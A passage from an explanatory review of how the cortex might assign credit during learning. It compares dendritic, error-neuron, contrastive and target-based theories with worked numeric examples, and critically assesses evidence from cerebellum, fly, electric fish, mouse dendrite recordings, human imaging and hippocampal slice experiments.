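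Payeur and colleagues simulated individual spikes in a network that learned XOR, a small standard task in which the network must respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on. For image classification, they replaced the spikes with average firing rates, which removed much of the timing noise, but the network was still less accurate than one trained with backpropagation. The proposal therefore gives a better account of how one axon could carry two signals than of how a large network of spiking neurons would learn from them.

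### What branching and inhibition add

The models above reduce a dendrite to one or two compartments. Real dendrites branch repeatedly, and inhibition acts at many points along them. Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*, worked out the gradient for a synapse on any branch of such a tree:

gradient = x × R × (E − V) × branch error

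Here x is the presynaptic activity and R is the branch's input resistance, which determines how far its voltage moves for a given current. E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the branch, and V is the branch's present voltage. A synapse could get every quantity locally except the branch error, which equals the error at the cell body multiplied by the fraction of a voltage change on the branch that reaches the cell body.

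If each branch passes a quarter of any voltage change to the next, a branch connected directly to the cell body receives a quarter of the cell body's error, and a branch one step further out receives a sixteenth. Shunting inhibition lowers a branch's resistance by opening channels that let current leak away. If it halves the resistance of the nearer branch, the outer branch's share falls to one thirty-second, while the nearer branch still receives a quarter. An inhibitory cell could therefore reduce learning on some branches without affecting others.

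Safaai and colleagues tested whether shunting inhibition could make up for replacing exact branch errors with a rough broadcast. An early comparison of three trained networks suggested that it could, but five new runs did not reproduce the result, and shunting had no general advantage when the networks started from matched conditions. With the main version of the broadcast, networks with shunting scored five to six percentage points below backpropagation on three sets of images. When each neuron had its own teaching signal and shared it among all its branches, a simple local rule came close to backpropagation. In these networks, at least, getting the right signal to each neuron was much harder than dividing it among the branches.

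This slightly narrows the case for dendrites made by von Hünerbein and colleagues, who argue that separate compartments are a "necessary" prerequisite for powerful learning that is fully local and has no phases. A few compartments may be enough, however. They also concede that a neuron might keep its signals apart by chemistry, timing or frequency, although nobody has shown that these can assign credit through a deep network.

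### In the firing of separate neurons

Dedicated neurons could instead carry the error. This is the classic form of predictive coding, which Rao and Ballard proposed in 1999. Each area predicts the activity of the area below it, and error neurons signal the difference between the predicted and actual activity. These differences quickly adjust the activity of the representation neurons, which stand for what the animal is seeing or hearing, and more slowly adjust the weights.

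As Max and colleagues explain, a network that predicts its sensory input and a network that classifies an image can use the same equations, with the input and the target exchanged. The chain can therefore serve as an example. Fix the output neuron at its target of 2, and let h be the activity of the hidden neuron. The two error neurons then signal

hidden error = h − 0.5 × 1

output error = 2 − 2 × h

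and h changes at a rate equal to twice the output error minus the hidden error. It starts at 0.5 and settles at 0.9, where the output error is 0.2 and the hidden error is 0.4. Each weight now changes in proportion to the error at its receiving neuron multiplied by the activity of its sending neuron. That gives 0.4 for the first weight and 0.18 for the second. With a second weight of −2, h settles at −0.7 and the first weight changes by −1.2, which is also the right direction.

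Once the network has settled, the hidden error equals the output error multiplied by the connecting weight, just as in backpropagation. But the two weights change in a ratio of about 2.2 to 1, whereas backpropagation would change them in a ratio of 4 to 1. The two methods agree exactly if the rule uses the activity from before the network settled.

Classic predictive coding needs very orderly wiring, with each error neuron matched to a particular representation neuron and each area connected only to its neighbours. The circuit that Max and colleagues published in 2026 relaxes both requirements. Representation neurons in layer 5 connect to representation neurons in other areas. Error neurons in layers 2 and 3 connect to error neurons in other areas, and these connections run the opposite way. Each error neuron adds up the errors it receives, weighted by its backward connections, and multiplies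 the total by the slope of the local representation neurons' response:

error = slope × sum of (backward weight × error from the other area)

It sends the result to nearby representation neurons, where it arrives in a different compartment from the forward input. As in Sacramento's model, each synapse then changes according to how far the error shifts activity in the cell body, multiplied by the presynaptic rate. Activity and learning run continuously, and the two populations can differ in size. The connections between areas, including those that skip areas, follow densities measured in the visual cortex of macaques.

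This theory predicts that the activity of layer 2/3 and layer 5 neurons in the same area is strongly correlated during learning, and that the error neurons stop firing once the animal has mastered the task. It also requires error signals to pass between sets of error neurons across several areas, which experimenters have not confirmed. Max and colleagues support their choice of layers with reports that layer 2/3 neurons in several cortical areas respond to mismatches. But these responses may direct attention to something surprising without guiding changes in synapses.

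It is also unclear which cortical layer does which job. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* proposes a model in which layer 2/3 makes a prediction from slightly delayed input and feedback, while layer 5, which receives the current input, holds the target. The loss is half the squared difference between prediction and target, and neither population consists of error neurons. Measurements of how these layers influence each other, such as those in *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif* (Vasilevskaya and Keller, 2026), should narrow the possibilities.

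Inhibition may have a more specific role in circuits with error neurons. Because layer 2/3 neurons rarely fire at rest, a model by Wilmes and colleagues (2025) uses separate neurons for positive and negative errors. One type of interneuron subtracts the expected stimulus from the actual one (or the reverse, for negative errors), and another divides the result by the stimulus's variance. A mismatch of 2 produces a signal of 2 when the variance is 1, but only 0.5 when the variance is 4. The network therefore learns quickly from surprises in a steady environment and learns little from them in an erratic one. Scaling errors this way would be useful in any of the theories, and experimenters could test for it by presenting the same mismatch in both settings.

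Delay is a problem for all the circuits described so far. A neuron's membrane smooths its input over tens of milliseconds, so by the time an error has crossed several areas, the activity that caused it may have changed. Many models avoid this by holding each stimulus constant until the network settles, but an animal can't control its input this way. Haider and colleagues (2021) proposed that a neuron's firing depends on its voltage plus a multiple of the voltage's rate of change. If a neuron's input rises by 1 millivolt every millisecond and its membrane has a time constant of 10 milliseconds, the voltage trails the input by 10 millivolts. Adding 10 times the voltage's rise per millisecond restores the missing 10 millivolts, so the neuron's output keeps up with its input. Real neurons show similar effects, partly because channels in the membrane oppose sustained activity. *From brains to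 AI*, from the European digital neuroscience platform EBRAINS, reports that the group behind a 2026 extension of the idea is now looking for signs of it in brain data.

### In the difference between two moments

Neurons might not need to represent the error at all. Lillicrap (2020) argued that feedback could change neurons' activity and that synapses could learn from the resulting differences. O'Reilly traces this idea to the Boltzmann machine of 1985, a network of randomly firing units that learned by comparing two phases of activity.

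In the minus phase, the network receives an input and settles on its own answer. In the plus phase, the correct outcome takes over the output neurons. Because connections run in both directions, the outcome also changes the activity of the hidden neurons. Each synapse then follows the rule of contrastive Hebbian learning:

dW = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

Here x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, and the signs indicate the phase. Suppose x is 1 throughout. If the outcome raises the receiving neuron from 0.4 to 0.6, the contrastive rule changes the weight by 0.6 − 0.4, or +0.2. If the neuron stays at 0.8, the weight does not change. Hebb's rule would strengthen the synapse more in the second case, because it depends on how active the two neurons are, not on whether the outcome made them more active than the network's own answer did.

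Equilibrium propagation, which Scellier and Bengio published in 2017, makes the connection with the gradient exact. In the second phase the outcome only pulls gently on the output neurons, with a strength β, and the rule divides the difference by β. The chain needs smaller weights to illustrate this, because with a weight of 2 in both directions the hidden and output neurons would excite each other without limit. Let the first weight be 0.6, the two-way weight 0.5 and the target 1. Without the pull, the hidden neuron settles at 0.8 and the output at 0.4. With it, both settle slightly higher, and the rule gives these changes:

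| Strength of pull (β) | Change in first weight | Change in two-way weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.353 | 0.731 |
| 0.01 | 0.395 | 0.793 |
| Exact gradient, sign reversed | 0.400 | 0.800 |

As the pull gets weaker, the changes approach the gradient. In a brain, however, ordinary noise could hide the effects of a very weak pull. Matching the gradient also requires the connection to have the same weight in both directions. The rule changes both weights equally, which would help keep them alike, but von Hünerbein and colleagues, discussing a related scheme, doubt that noisy and irregular neurons could make equal changes in the two directions.

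O'Reilly's temporal derivative theory is a proposed explanation of how the two phases arise in a real brain. It relies on the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with most of the cortex. Pulvinar neurons receive many fairly weak inputs from layer 6 of higher cortical areas. According to the theory, these inputs produce a prediction. The neurons also receive a few very strong inputs from layer 5 neurons in lower areas, which burst every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent. Each burst replaces the prediction with what actually happened. The pulvinar sends both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other, so a full cycle of prediction and outcome takes about 200 milliseconds.

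The synapse still has to subtract one phase from the other. O'Reilly suggests that it does this with two enzymes, both driven by the calcium that enters an active synapse. CaMKII, which promotes strengthening, would respond quickly, while DAPK1, which promotes weakening, would respond slowly. Suppose activity has been steady at 0.4 and rises to 0.6, and the enzymes follow it with time constants of 50 and 200 milliseconds (figures chosen only for illustration). After 100 milliseconds the fast enzyme is at 0.57 and the slow one at 0.48, so the synapse strengthens. If activity instead holds steady at 0.8, both enzymes reach 0.8 and their effects cancel out.

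The neuron's activity also changes when the outcome ends. If the neuron in the earlier example goes from 0.4 to 0.6 and back to 0.4 for the next prediction, its synapse gains 0.2 and then loses it. The theory therefore works only if synapses learn more near the end of each outcome than at other times, and the rhythm of the layer 5 bursts might provide the timing. *Theta Coordinated Error-Driven Learning in the Hippocampus* (Ketz, Morkonda and O'Reilly, 2013) had earlier used a natural rhythm in a similar way. In its simulations, different parts of the hippocampus's theta cycle served as the phases, and the network could store significantly more memories than one that used Hebbian learning.

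### In a target reached before synapses change

In target propagation, the feedback tells each area what its activity should have been. Every area has a backward function, g, which the network trains to estimate the activity of one area from the activity of the next. A widely used version sets

hidden target = h + g(target output) − g(actual output)

and each synapse then changes in proportion to the gap between the hidden neuron's target and its actual activity, multiplied by the synapse's input. In the chain with a second weight of 2, a well-trained g simply halves its input. The hidden target is 0.5 + 1 − 0.5, or 1, and the gap is +0.5. With a second weight of −2, the hidden target is −1 and the gap is −1.5. The signs are right, but the sizes differ from backpropagation's +2 and −6, because target propagation divides the output error by the weight where backpropagation multiplies by it.

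The backward connections no longer have to equal the forward ones, but they have to learn to invert the forward mapping. An exact inverse is impossible when many neurons converge on a few, because different patterns in the lower area can produce the same pattern in the higher one. Subtracting g(actual output) removes some of the resulting mistakes. Anatomically, the scheme requires a feedback pathway that carries enough information to reconstruct the lower area's activity, and neurons that can represent a target and their actual activity separately.

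Prospective configuration goes further, because the neurons take on the activity that learning should produce before the synapses change. The weights then change to make that activity permanent. In the predictive coding example, the hidden neuron moved from 0.5 to 0.9 while both weights stayed fixed. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, consider this a different principle of credit assignment from backpropagation, in which the weights change first and new activity follows.

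Song and colleagues claim that this makes learning more efficient in many situations that animals face, in part because new learning interferes less with old memories. Suppose, for example, that someone has learned that a kettle on the stove will produce a whistle and steam. One hidden neuron responds to the kettle and drives one output for the whistle and another for steam, and all three weights are 1. The whistle breaks, so its target drops to 0 while the target for steam remains 1. Backpropagation lowers the weight to the whistle output, but it also lowers the weight into the hidden neuron that both outputs share, so the network's prediction for steam also falls.

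With predictive coding, the hidden neuron first settles at 0.67, a compromise between the targets. At that level the steam output is too low, so the steam weight rises while the other two weights fall. A full step of the rule lowers the expected whistle to 0.37 and leaves the expected steam at 0.81. A backpropagation step that lowers the whistle by the same amount leaves the steam at 0.61. Backpropagation would correct the steam prediction over the next few kettles, so predictive coding helps most when an animal has only a few chances to learn.

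Prospective configuration requires the network to settle before its synapses change much, and an animal that meets a new situation every few hundred milliseconds may not have time for that. The theory's distinctive prediction is that neurons shift towards their later, learned pattern of activity before the weights change. Song and colleagues also report that the theory reproduces some surprising results from learning experiments with people and rats.

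A related model from Meulemans and colleagues, deep feedback control, would reach the target faster by using a controller that compares the output with the target and sends a correction to every area at once. In a 2022 version, the correction is strong enough to dominate the neurons' activity, and the synapses change so that the network needs less correction next time. Von Hünerbein and colleagues think this broad feedback matches the cortex better than feedback that retraces the forward connections step by step. But the brain would need something to act as the controller.

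### Does only one theory meet Marr's three levels?

In June 2026 O'Reilly concluded that the temporal derivative theory is the only current account of cortical learning that is sufficient at all three of Marr's levels. He calls this conclusion "deliberately provocative". His criteria are reasonable, but rival theories meet them better than he suggests.

O'Reilly accepts only backpropagation at the level of computation, but this does not rule out Sacramento's model, burst coding or the error neuron circuit, which all approximate it too. The achievements of large language models do not directly support any of these circuits, since engineers trained those models with ordinary backpropagation. O'Reilly's spiking simulations learn a wide range of cognitive tasks, which is good evidence that his mechanism works, but they are far from human-level intelligence. If Song and colleagues are right, backpropagation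 may not be the best standard for judging how animals learn.

O'Reilly's case is stronger at the level of the algorithm. If the cortex's two-way excitatory connections carry the error, a theory needs no special error neurons or separate pathways between them. He says there is no significant evidence for such pathways. Max and colleagues interpret the evidence differently, citing many reports of mismatch responses in layer 2/3. O'Reilly also objects that predictive coding sends only errors forward, although higher areas clearly represent the stimulus itself. That is a fair criticism of Rao and Ballard's model, but it does not apply to the newer error neuron circuit, in which representation neurons carry the forward signal.

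The theory has the most gaps in its account of the biological mechanism. O'Reilly says that the two enzymes would compute the difference if one responds faster than the other, but their speeds have yet to be established. The main experimental support comes from *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (Jang, Flores and colleagues, 2026), which found that rising activity strengthened synapses and falling activity weakened them in slices of mouse hippocampus. However, the theory is about the neocortex, and O'Reilly co-wrote the paper. The rival theories also involve real cells, such as interneurons that contact apical dendrites and layer 5 neurons that burst, but none of these theories has a complete chain of evidence from molecule to behaviour.

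Aceituno and colleagues (2023) lend some support to O'Reilly's approach, although they worked with deep feedback control, which belongs to a competing tradition. They doubted that a neuron could subtract one compartment's activity from another's and send the result to the right synapse, and proposed instead that synapses use the change in activity over time. Their version learned slowly, however, and they did not show that it could train large spiking networks.

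O'Reilly ends by calling for more extensive empirical research to choose between the possible mechanisms, and the theories predict different results. If the error is explicit, a recording from the relevant apical dendrites or layer 2/3 neurons should show a signal that differs from cell to cell and indicates whether each cell should become more or less active. If O'Reilly is right, each recording should show only the current prediction or outcome, and the error should appear only when an experimenter subtracts one from the other.

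## What experiments have found about teaching signals

To recognise a teaching signal in a recording, an experimenter needs to know where in the cell it would arrive and whether that cell should become more or less active. Both are usually unclear in the cortex, but neuroscientists know them in several simpler circuits, where the evidence for a teaching signal is much stronger.

### Circuits with a known teacher

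The cerebellum's Purkinje cells receive two kinds of excitatory input. More than 100,000 thin parallel fibres bring each cell information about the body's movements and surroundings. The other input usually comes from a single climbing fibre, which starts in a cluster of neurons in the brainstem and winds around the cell's dendrites. Around 1970, James Albus and David Marr independently proposed that the climbing fibre carries a teaching signal. Masao Ito and colleagues later found that parallel fibre synapses weaken if they are repeatedly active together with the climbing fibre.

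Blinking shows how this could improve behaviour. If an experimenter plays a tone to a rabbit and then blows air at its eye, the air puff makes certain climbing fibres fire. The parallel fibres that were active during the tone lose some of their effect on the Purkinje cells, so after many repetitions those cells fall quiet when the tone sounds. Purkinje cells inhibit the neurons that trigger a blink, so when they fall quiet, the eyelid can close before the puff arrives. Because each Purkinje cell has its own climbing fibre, the teaching signal can differ from cell to cell. It doesn't always indicate an error, though, since some climbing fibres also respond to rewards.

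Fruit flies store memories of smells in a structure called the mushroom body. On each side of the brain, about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells respond to smells, and any one smell activates only a small fraction of them. Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. An electric shock activates a particular set of dopamine neurons, and the dopamine weakens the synapses from recently active Kenyon cells to output neurons that promote approach. The fly then avoids the smell that came before the shock. Experimenters can create the same kind of memory without a shock by activating these dopamine neurons while the fly smells something. Different dopamine neurons supply different compartments of the mushroom body, so this teaching signal is more specific than a single signal broadcast to all neurons but less specific than a separate value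 for each neuron.

Learning in mormyrids, a family of African electric fish, passes through two layers of cells, which makes it a closer comparison for the cortex. These fish find prey partly by sensing weak electric fields, but they also give off electric pulses of their own. According to *A History of Corollary Discharge*, these pulses are much stronger than the prey's signals, and the fish's receptors respond to each one for about 100 milliseconds. Shutting out all input for that long would hide the prey, so the fish's electrosensory lobe learns to predict the effect of each pulse and subtract it.

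Curtis Bell demonstrated this in paralysed fish, whose brains still issued the command for a pulse even though no pulse followed. He delivered an artificial pulse with each command. Neurons in the lobe at first responded with long, complex changes in firing, but after many repetitions the responses became much smaller. When he then left out the artificial pulse, the command alone produced roughly the opposite of the original response, known as a negative image.

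*An Internal Model Architecture for Novelty Detection* describes how a single cell could learn such an image. Sensory input reaches the cell's basal dendrites, while information about the command reaches its apical dendrites through synapses that follow an anti-Hebbian rule, weakening when their input and the cell fire together. Suppose the fish's own pulse raises a cell's firing by ten spikes a second, 40 milliseconds after the command. The synapses active at that moment weaken until they lower the firing by ten. If a passing worm then adds three spikes a second, the cell's firing rises by three. The cell needs no separate teaching signal, because the response that remains after the subtraction is the error.

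The rule works less simply for the medium ganglion cells, which form the lobe's middle layer and inhibit its output cells. In a seminar abstract on the website World Wide, the theorist Larry Abbott compares them to Purkinje cells and says their role had remained mysterious. If one of these cells cancelled its own sensory input perfectly, its firing would no longer change after a pulse, and it would have no prediction to pass on.

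*Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish* (Muller, Zadina and colleagues, 2019) found that medium ganglion cells handle learning and signalling in separate compartments. Each cell fires broad spikes, which control how its synapses change, and narrow spikes, which travel along its axon to the output cells. The sensory input that drives learning affects the two kinds of spike differently. The cell can therefore keep learning from the fish's pulses while it sends out its prediction, without alternating between phases. The apical-dendrite and burst theories propose a similar separation for the cortex.

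The output cells also need predictions with the right sign, since some fire more when the electric field strengthens and others fire less. Backpropagation would solve this by sending an error from the output cells to the middle layer. Muller and colleagues found that the fish's wiring already solves it, because each output cell receives input from middle-layer cells that learn what it needs. A later electron-microscope map of the lobe showed that it always pairs cells whose synapses change quickly with cells whose synapses change slowly, according to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. Random noise disrupts the fast cells more easily, and the slow ones add stability.

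Fixed wiring can assign credit in the fish because every mormyrid has the same task of removing the effects of its own pulses. A human cortex has to learn tasks such as reading, for which evolution could not have arranged the connections in advance. The cortex also has many more layers, and its feedback may serve perception as well as learning. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* notes that the data from awake animals needed to test theories of this feedback have only recently become available.

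### Opposite signals in the dendrites of mice

In Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT, Francioni and colleagues had mice control a picture on a screen directly with a few of their cortical neurons. The researchers chose what each of these neurons would contribute to the task, so they knew its contribution. The study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. A preprint from January 2025 describes the experiment in detail, although its figures may differ from the published ones.

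Each of six mice had its head held still under a microscope that recorded a fluorescent marker of calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. In each mouse, the experimenters chose eight or ten layer 5 pyramidal neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, and divided them at random into two equal groups. Activity in the "plus" group turned a striped pattern towards horizontal, and activity in the "minus" group turned it towards vertical. The mouse received sugar water if the difference between the groups' average activity reached a set level within 28 seconds.

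In the earlier three-neuron chain, the correct change to the first weight depended on the sign of the second. In this experiment, the recorded neurons correspond to the hidden neuron, the screen corresponds to the output, and the experimenters set the second weight. A useful teaching signal should therefore have opposite signs in the two groups of neurons, whereas a scalar signal should affect both groups the same way.

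As the mice learned, their success rate rose from 63 per cent of trials in the first eight days to 80 per cent in the following six (chance was 50 per cent). The minus neurons became less active, while the plus neurons stayed about as active as before.

The experimenters recorded each neuron's apical dendrite at two heights, close to the cell body and just below the start of the tuft. Activity at the two sites nearly always rose together, so the upper recording alone would mostly have duplicated the lower one. The experimenters therefore fitted a line to the sizes of each neuron's paired events and measured how far each upper event fell above or below it. If an event of size 10 near the cell body usually goes with one of size 12 higher up, an upper event of 15 counts as +3 and one of 9 counts as −3. Earlier work in brain slices supports this measure. For the same number of spikes, the dendritic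 signal was larger when current entered the upper dendrite than when it entered the cell body.

The error was the distance between the current activity and the target. The average dendritic signal, in standard deviations, depended on both the group and the direction in which the error was moving:

| | Error falling | Error rising |
|---|---|---|
| Plus neurons | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| Minus neurons | −0.14 | 0.05 |

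The dendrites of plus neurons were relatively more active while the error was falling, and those of minus neurons while it was rising, as expected from a vectorized signal. The difference between the groups was small, about 0.15 of a standard deviation in each column, and the statistical tests probably overstate its certainty. With six mice and at most five neurons per group in each mouse, there were at most 30 neurons in each group. Yet the tests used between 240 and 292 values per group, so they must have included the same neurons on many different days. The consistency across mice is more reassuring. All six showed the pattern, which would happen once in 64 times if each mouse were equally likely to show the pattern or its reverse.

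The task creates a confound, since activity in plus neurons lowers the error by design. Measuring dendritic events against the fitted line removes much of this problem, and the pattern also held in neurons whose cell bodies were equally active while the error rose and fell. However, some neurons that had no effect on the screen but tended to fire with one of the groups showed the same dendritic pattern as that group. The brain may infer a neuron's role partly from which other neurons it fires with, which would be a reasonable approximation. Alternatively, neurons that fire together may share inputs, and the dendritic signals may reflect those inputs without assigning credit.

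The dendrites also carried some information about success. A program trained on their signals could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded trials 63 per cent of the time in the two seconds after the result, compared with 52 per cent when the experimenters shuffled the labels. In the two seconds before the result, it identified coming successes 57 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent with shuffled labels. Both scores were modest but reliably above chance over 83 sessions. Many neurons had no event in these short windows, and the experimenters gave them a value of zero, which may have lowered the scores. What the mouse saw could have raised the 57 per cent score, because the pattern on the screen is close to horizontal just before a success.

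The dendritic signals followed the change in the error, whereas backpropagation would make them depend on its size. Suppose the pattern is 60 degrees from the target, moves to 30 degrees and stops there. Under backpropagation, the teaching signal would shrink but remain, while a signal that follows the change would last only as long as the movement. Francioni and colleagues suggest that their results might also fit target propagation.

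These results support the theories that place an explicit error in the apical dendrite, and they count against a single broadcast as the only signal reaching cortical neurons. They fit O'Reilly's theory less well, since it requires no special error signal in any part of the cell. They do not settle which of the dendritic theories is right. The microscope recorded each site about 15 times a second, which is too slow to separate bursts from single spikes, so the recordings cannot test burst coding directly. The mouse's brain also had to discover which cells helped and which hurt, but because those cells controlled the screen directly, it did not have to pass an error back through several areas. It is still unknown whether such errors travel between areas or arise separately in each one.

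Climbing fibres have long provided evidence of teaching signals that differ between Purkinje cells, so the preprint goes too far in calling its finding the first biological evidence of a vectorized instructive signal in the brain. In a later statement to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Harnett limited the claim to the cortex, which is easier to defend.

### Whether the dendritic signals change synapses

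Francioni and colleagues also tested whether mice need these signals to learn. In a second set of mice (four, judging by the number of sessions), they used light to activate inhibitory neurons in layer 1, which act on the apical tufts. The difference between the plus and minus groups disappeared, and the mice no longer improved. On days 9 to 14 they succeeded on 56 per cent of trials, which was not reliably better than chance.

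However, the light also reduced the rate of events near the cell bodies, almost fivefold in separate recordings. The experimenters had set each mouse's target based on its activity with the light on, so the task was not simply out of reach. But the other mice had learned mostly by reducing the activity of their minus neurons, and neurons that are already nearly silent have little activity left to reduce. The mice that failed to learn may have done so because their neurons were too inactive, regardless of what happened to the teaching signal.

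Nobody measured the synapses, so it is also uncertain whether the signals changed them. When the pattern drifts the wrong way, input to the dendrites might help the mouse correct it immediately without changing any synapses. Like teaching signals, such corrections would need opposite signs in the two groups, and blocking them would lower the number of rewards. Francioni and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say how much the signals guide activity from moment to moment and how much they change synapses.

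The study's best evidence that the signals teach is that their signs predicted how the neurons' activity changed over the two weeks. This is suggestive, but the task rewarded exactly those changes, so anything that distinguished plus neurons from minus neurons would have predicted them, whether or not it caused them.

Suppressing the dendritic signals only after a mouse had mastered the task could help to separate the two explanations. If the mouse's performance did not suffer, the signals would look much more like teaching signals than control signals. Measuring the strength of individual synapses before and after training would be a more direct test.

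Experimenters could also change a neuron's role, which stayed fixed in the study by Francioni and colleagues. *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* describes a related task in which one neuron in a mouse's motor cortex moved a reward port towards the mouse's mouth. The experimenters chose a different neuron at the start of each session, so a neuron that controlled the port one day could have no control over it on another. Recordings from apical dendrites in a task like this would show whether the signal changes with the neuron's role.

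### Gradients and the human visual system

Recordings from people have much less detail, but they can cover the whole visual hierarchy at once. If the brain used something like backpropagation there, activity related to the gradients might be detectable from outside the skull. Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for this activity in two existing sets of recordings.

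One set came from eight people in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks blood flow to show where brain activity occurs. Each person viewed thousands of photographs and judged whether they had seen them before. The other set came from four people who viewed 22,500 pictures while magnetoencephalography (MEG) measured their brains' magnetic fields. MEG times activity to within a small fraction of a second but locates it less precisely than functional MRI.

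The main model was DINOv3, a vision network that learns from images without labels. For every picture, Raugel and colleagues calculated the network's activity in 12 layers and the gradients that backpropagation sends back through them. They fitted a linear formula to predict the brain responses from either the activity or the gradients, and tested it on pictures left out of the fitting. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

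If the brain used backpropagation, events should follow a fairly definite order. The network's early layers should match areas close to the eyes first, and its later layers should match higher areas slightly afterwards. The gradients should then appear in reverse order, starting in the higher areas and moving down. Each area should also match the activity and gradients of the same layers.

The ordinary activity behaved as expected. Areas further from the primary visual cortex tended to match later layers (a correlation of 0.35), and early layers matched the MEG recordings sooner than later layers did. The gradients also predicted brain responses, and adding them to the ordinary activity improved the predictions, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after the picture appeared. But the gradients did not match the brain in the expected order. Areas further from the primary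 visual cortex tended to match the gradients of earlier layers (a correlation of −0.27). The gradients of all the layers matched the MEG recordings best at the same moment, which was also when the final layer's ordinary activity matched best, so there was no sign of errors travelling back down the hierarchy. The general pattern was similar when Raugel and colleagues combined the results of eight vision models.

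The fact that gradients predict brain responses is weaker evidence for backpropagation than it may seem. A network calculates its gradients partly from its own activity, so they contain information about the picture as well as the error. A linear formula that uses only the activity can miss some of the information about the picture, and adding the gradients can supply it. Gradients might also be larger for pictures that are unusual or hard to interpret, and people could pay more attention to such pictures even if their brains never compute gradients.

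The wrong order is not strong evidence against backpropagation either. In the MEG recordings, the network's ordinary activity reached a correlation of only about 0.08, which when squared means that the model accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation. Low scores are common when recordings are this noisy, and they do not make the result false, but a teaching signal could easily be somewhere in the large share of brain activity left unexplained. The reversed order of the gradients across brain areas was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

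Neither dataset measured whether people got better at anything. An adult may have little to learn from looking at photographs, in which case any teaching signals would be faint. The gradients also depend on the network's training goal. If the brain used backpropagation to pursue a different goal, its gradients would differ from those of DINOv3. The brain's gradients would also change with experience. When Raugel and colleagues trained DINOv3 from scratch, the extra predictive power of the gradients peaked after 10,000 of 500,000 training steps and then declined. Nobody knows which stage of the model's training best corresponds to an adult human.

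The result is clearest as evidence against a literal version of backpropagation, in which errors travel down the visual hierarchy after each picture and produce a visible response in every area. It bears less on the circuits Sacramento, Max and their colleagues proposed, because these handle activity and errors at the same time. Those circuits would represent errors in apical dendrites or particular cortical layers, and Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot separate cortical layers or detect learning at single synapses. They suggest that invasive recordings or studies of animals learning a controlled task may be needed, which is the approach Harnett's laboratory took.

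### Rising and falling activity in brain slices

Experimenters can test the contrastive rule in O'Reilly's theory at a single synapse by changing the level of activity partway through a stimulus. They can't look for a separate error signal, because the theory doesn't include one.

Jang and colleagues tried this in slices of hippocampus from mice aged 16 to 18 days. They stimulated the fibres leading to a CA1 neuron with 25 or 50 pulses a second and injected a matching weaker or stronger current into the neuron. Each stimulus lasted 200 milliseconds, the length of one cycle of prediction and outcome in the theory, and its level could change halfway through. They repeated the stimulus ten times with 400-millisecond pauses and measured the strength of the synapses half an hour later.

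The predictions can be worked out by counting low activity as 1 and high activity as 2 in both the sending and the receiving neuron. Multiplying the two neurons' activities gives 1 for a low half and 4 for a high half. Hebb's rule adds the products for the two halves, while the contrastive rule subtracts the first from the second. The last column gives the measured strength as a multiple of its starting value, with the standard error.

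| Activity | Hebb's rule | Contrastive rule | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 5 | +3 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| High, then low | 5 | −3 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| Low throughout | 2 | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| High throughout | 8 | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The contrast between the first two rows is the strongest result. Both conditions delivered the same total stimulation in a different order, but the synapses changed in opposite directions, so a rule that depends only on the total amount of activity cannot explain the result. The difference of 0.69 is nearly four times its standard error, even though each condition included only 12 to 18 cells.

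The results for the steady conditions are less conclusive. With only 12 cells, the low-activity result is compatible with anything from a moderate weakening to a strengthening of more than 40 per cent. The high-activity result is more precise, but it differs from the rising condition by 0.33, slightly less than twice the standard error of that difference. The comparison between high and rising activity matters because the equal totals may not have produced equal effects inside the cell. Neurons often fire less as a current continues, and synapses can release more or less neurotransmitter as a train of pulses goes on. The rising condition may simply have let in more calcium at its peak, as an older theory based on calcium levels would require. If so, high activity throughout should also have strengthened the synapses. It apparently didn't, but a larger sample would make that much more convincing.

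Jang and colleagues also report that the neurons often fired less than they expected from the injected current. They kept the currents fixed because they think the neuron's overall voltage matters more to the synapse than its exact number of spikes. They may be right, but the experiment therefore controlled the input to each cell more tightly than the cell's activity, which is what the theory is about.

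The theory requires synapses to learn less once the outcome has passed, and the pauses between stimuli provide indirect evidence about whether they do. Activity dropped to rest after each 200-millisecond stimulus, and it dropped most in the two conditions that ended on high activity. The rising condition still left a lasting increase, so if the contrastive rule is right, the drop must have had little effect on the synapses. The experiment does not show why, and it did not measure either of O'Reilly's two enzymes.

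As in the early spike-timing experiments, the fluid around the slices contained more calcium (2 millimolar) than a living brain does. Inglebert and colleagues' findings suggest that the result is more likely to hold at natural calcium levels because the stimulation was fast, but nobody can be sure without repeating the experiment at those levels.

Results from the hippocampus of very young mice also may not apply to the adult neocortex. Jang and colleagues argue that the same mechanism should operate in both. They propose that CA1 neurons and layer 5 neocortical neurons combine this slow form of learning with BTSP, which would handle rapid changes. So far the evidence for the slow form comes only from CA1.

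If the finding holds up, it will support all theories in which synapses compare activity at two moments, including equilibrium propagation and O'Reilly's theory. It would not rule out teaching signals in dendrites. Input to an apical dendrite could raise or lower a neuron's activity, and the synapses could learn from that change, much as Aceituno and colleagues suggested for deep feedback control. The mouse experiment, where dendritic signals also followed a change over time, is only loosely similar. Francioni and colleagues averaged the error over two seconds, ten times the period that Jang and colleagues tested, and the dendritic signals followed a change in the error on the screen, not in the activity at a synapse.

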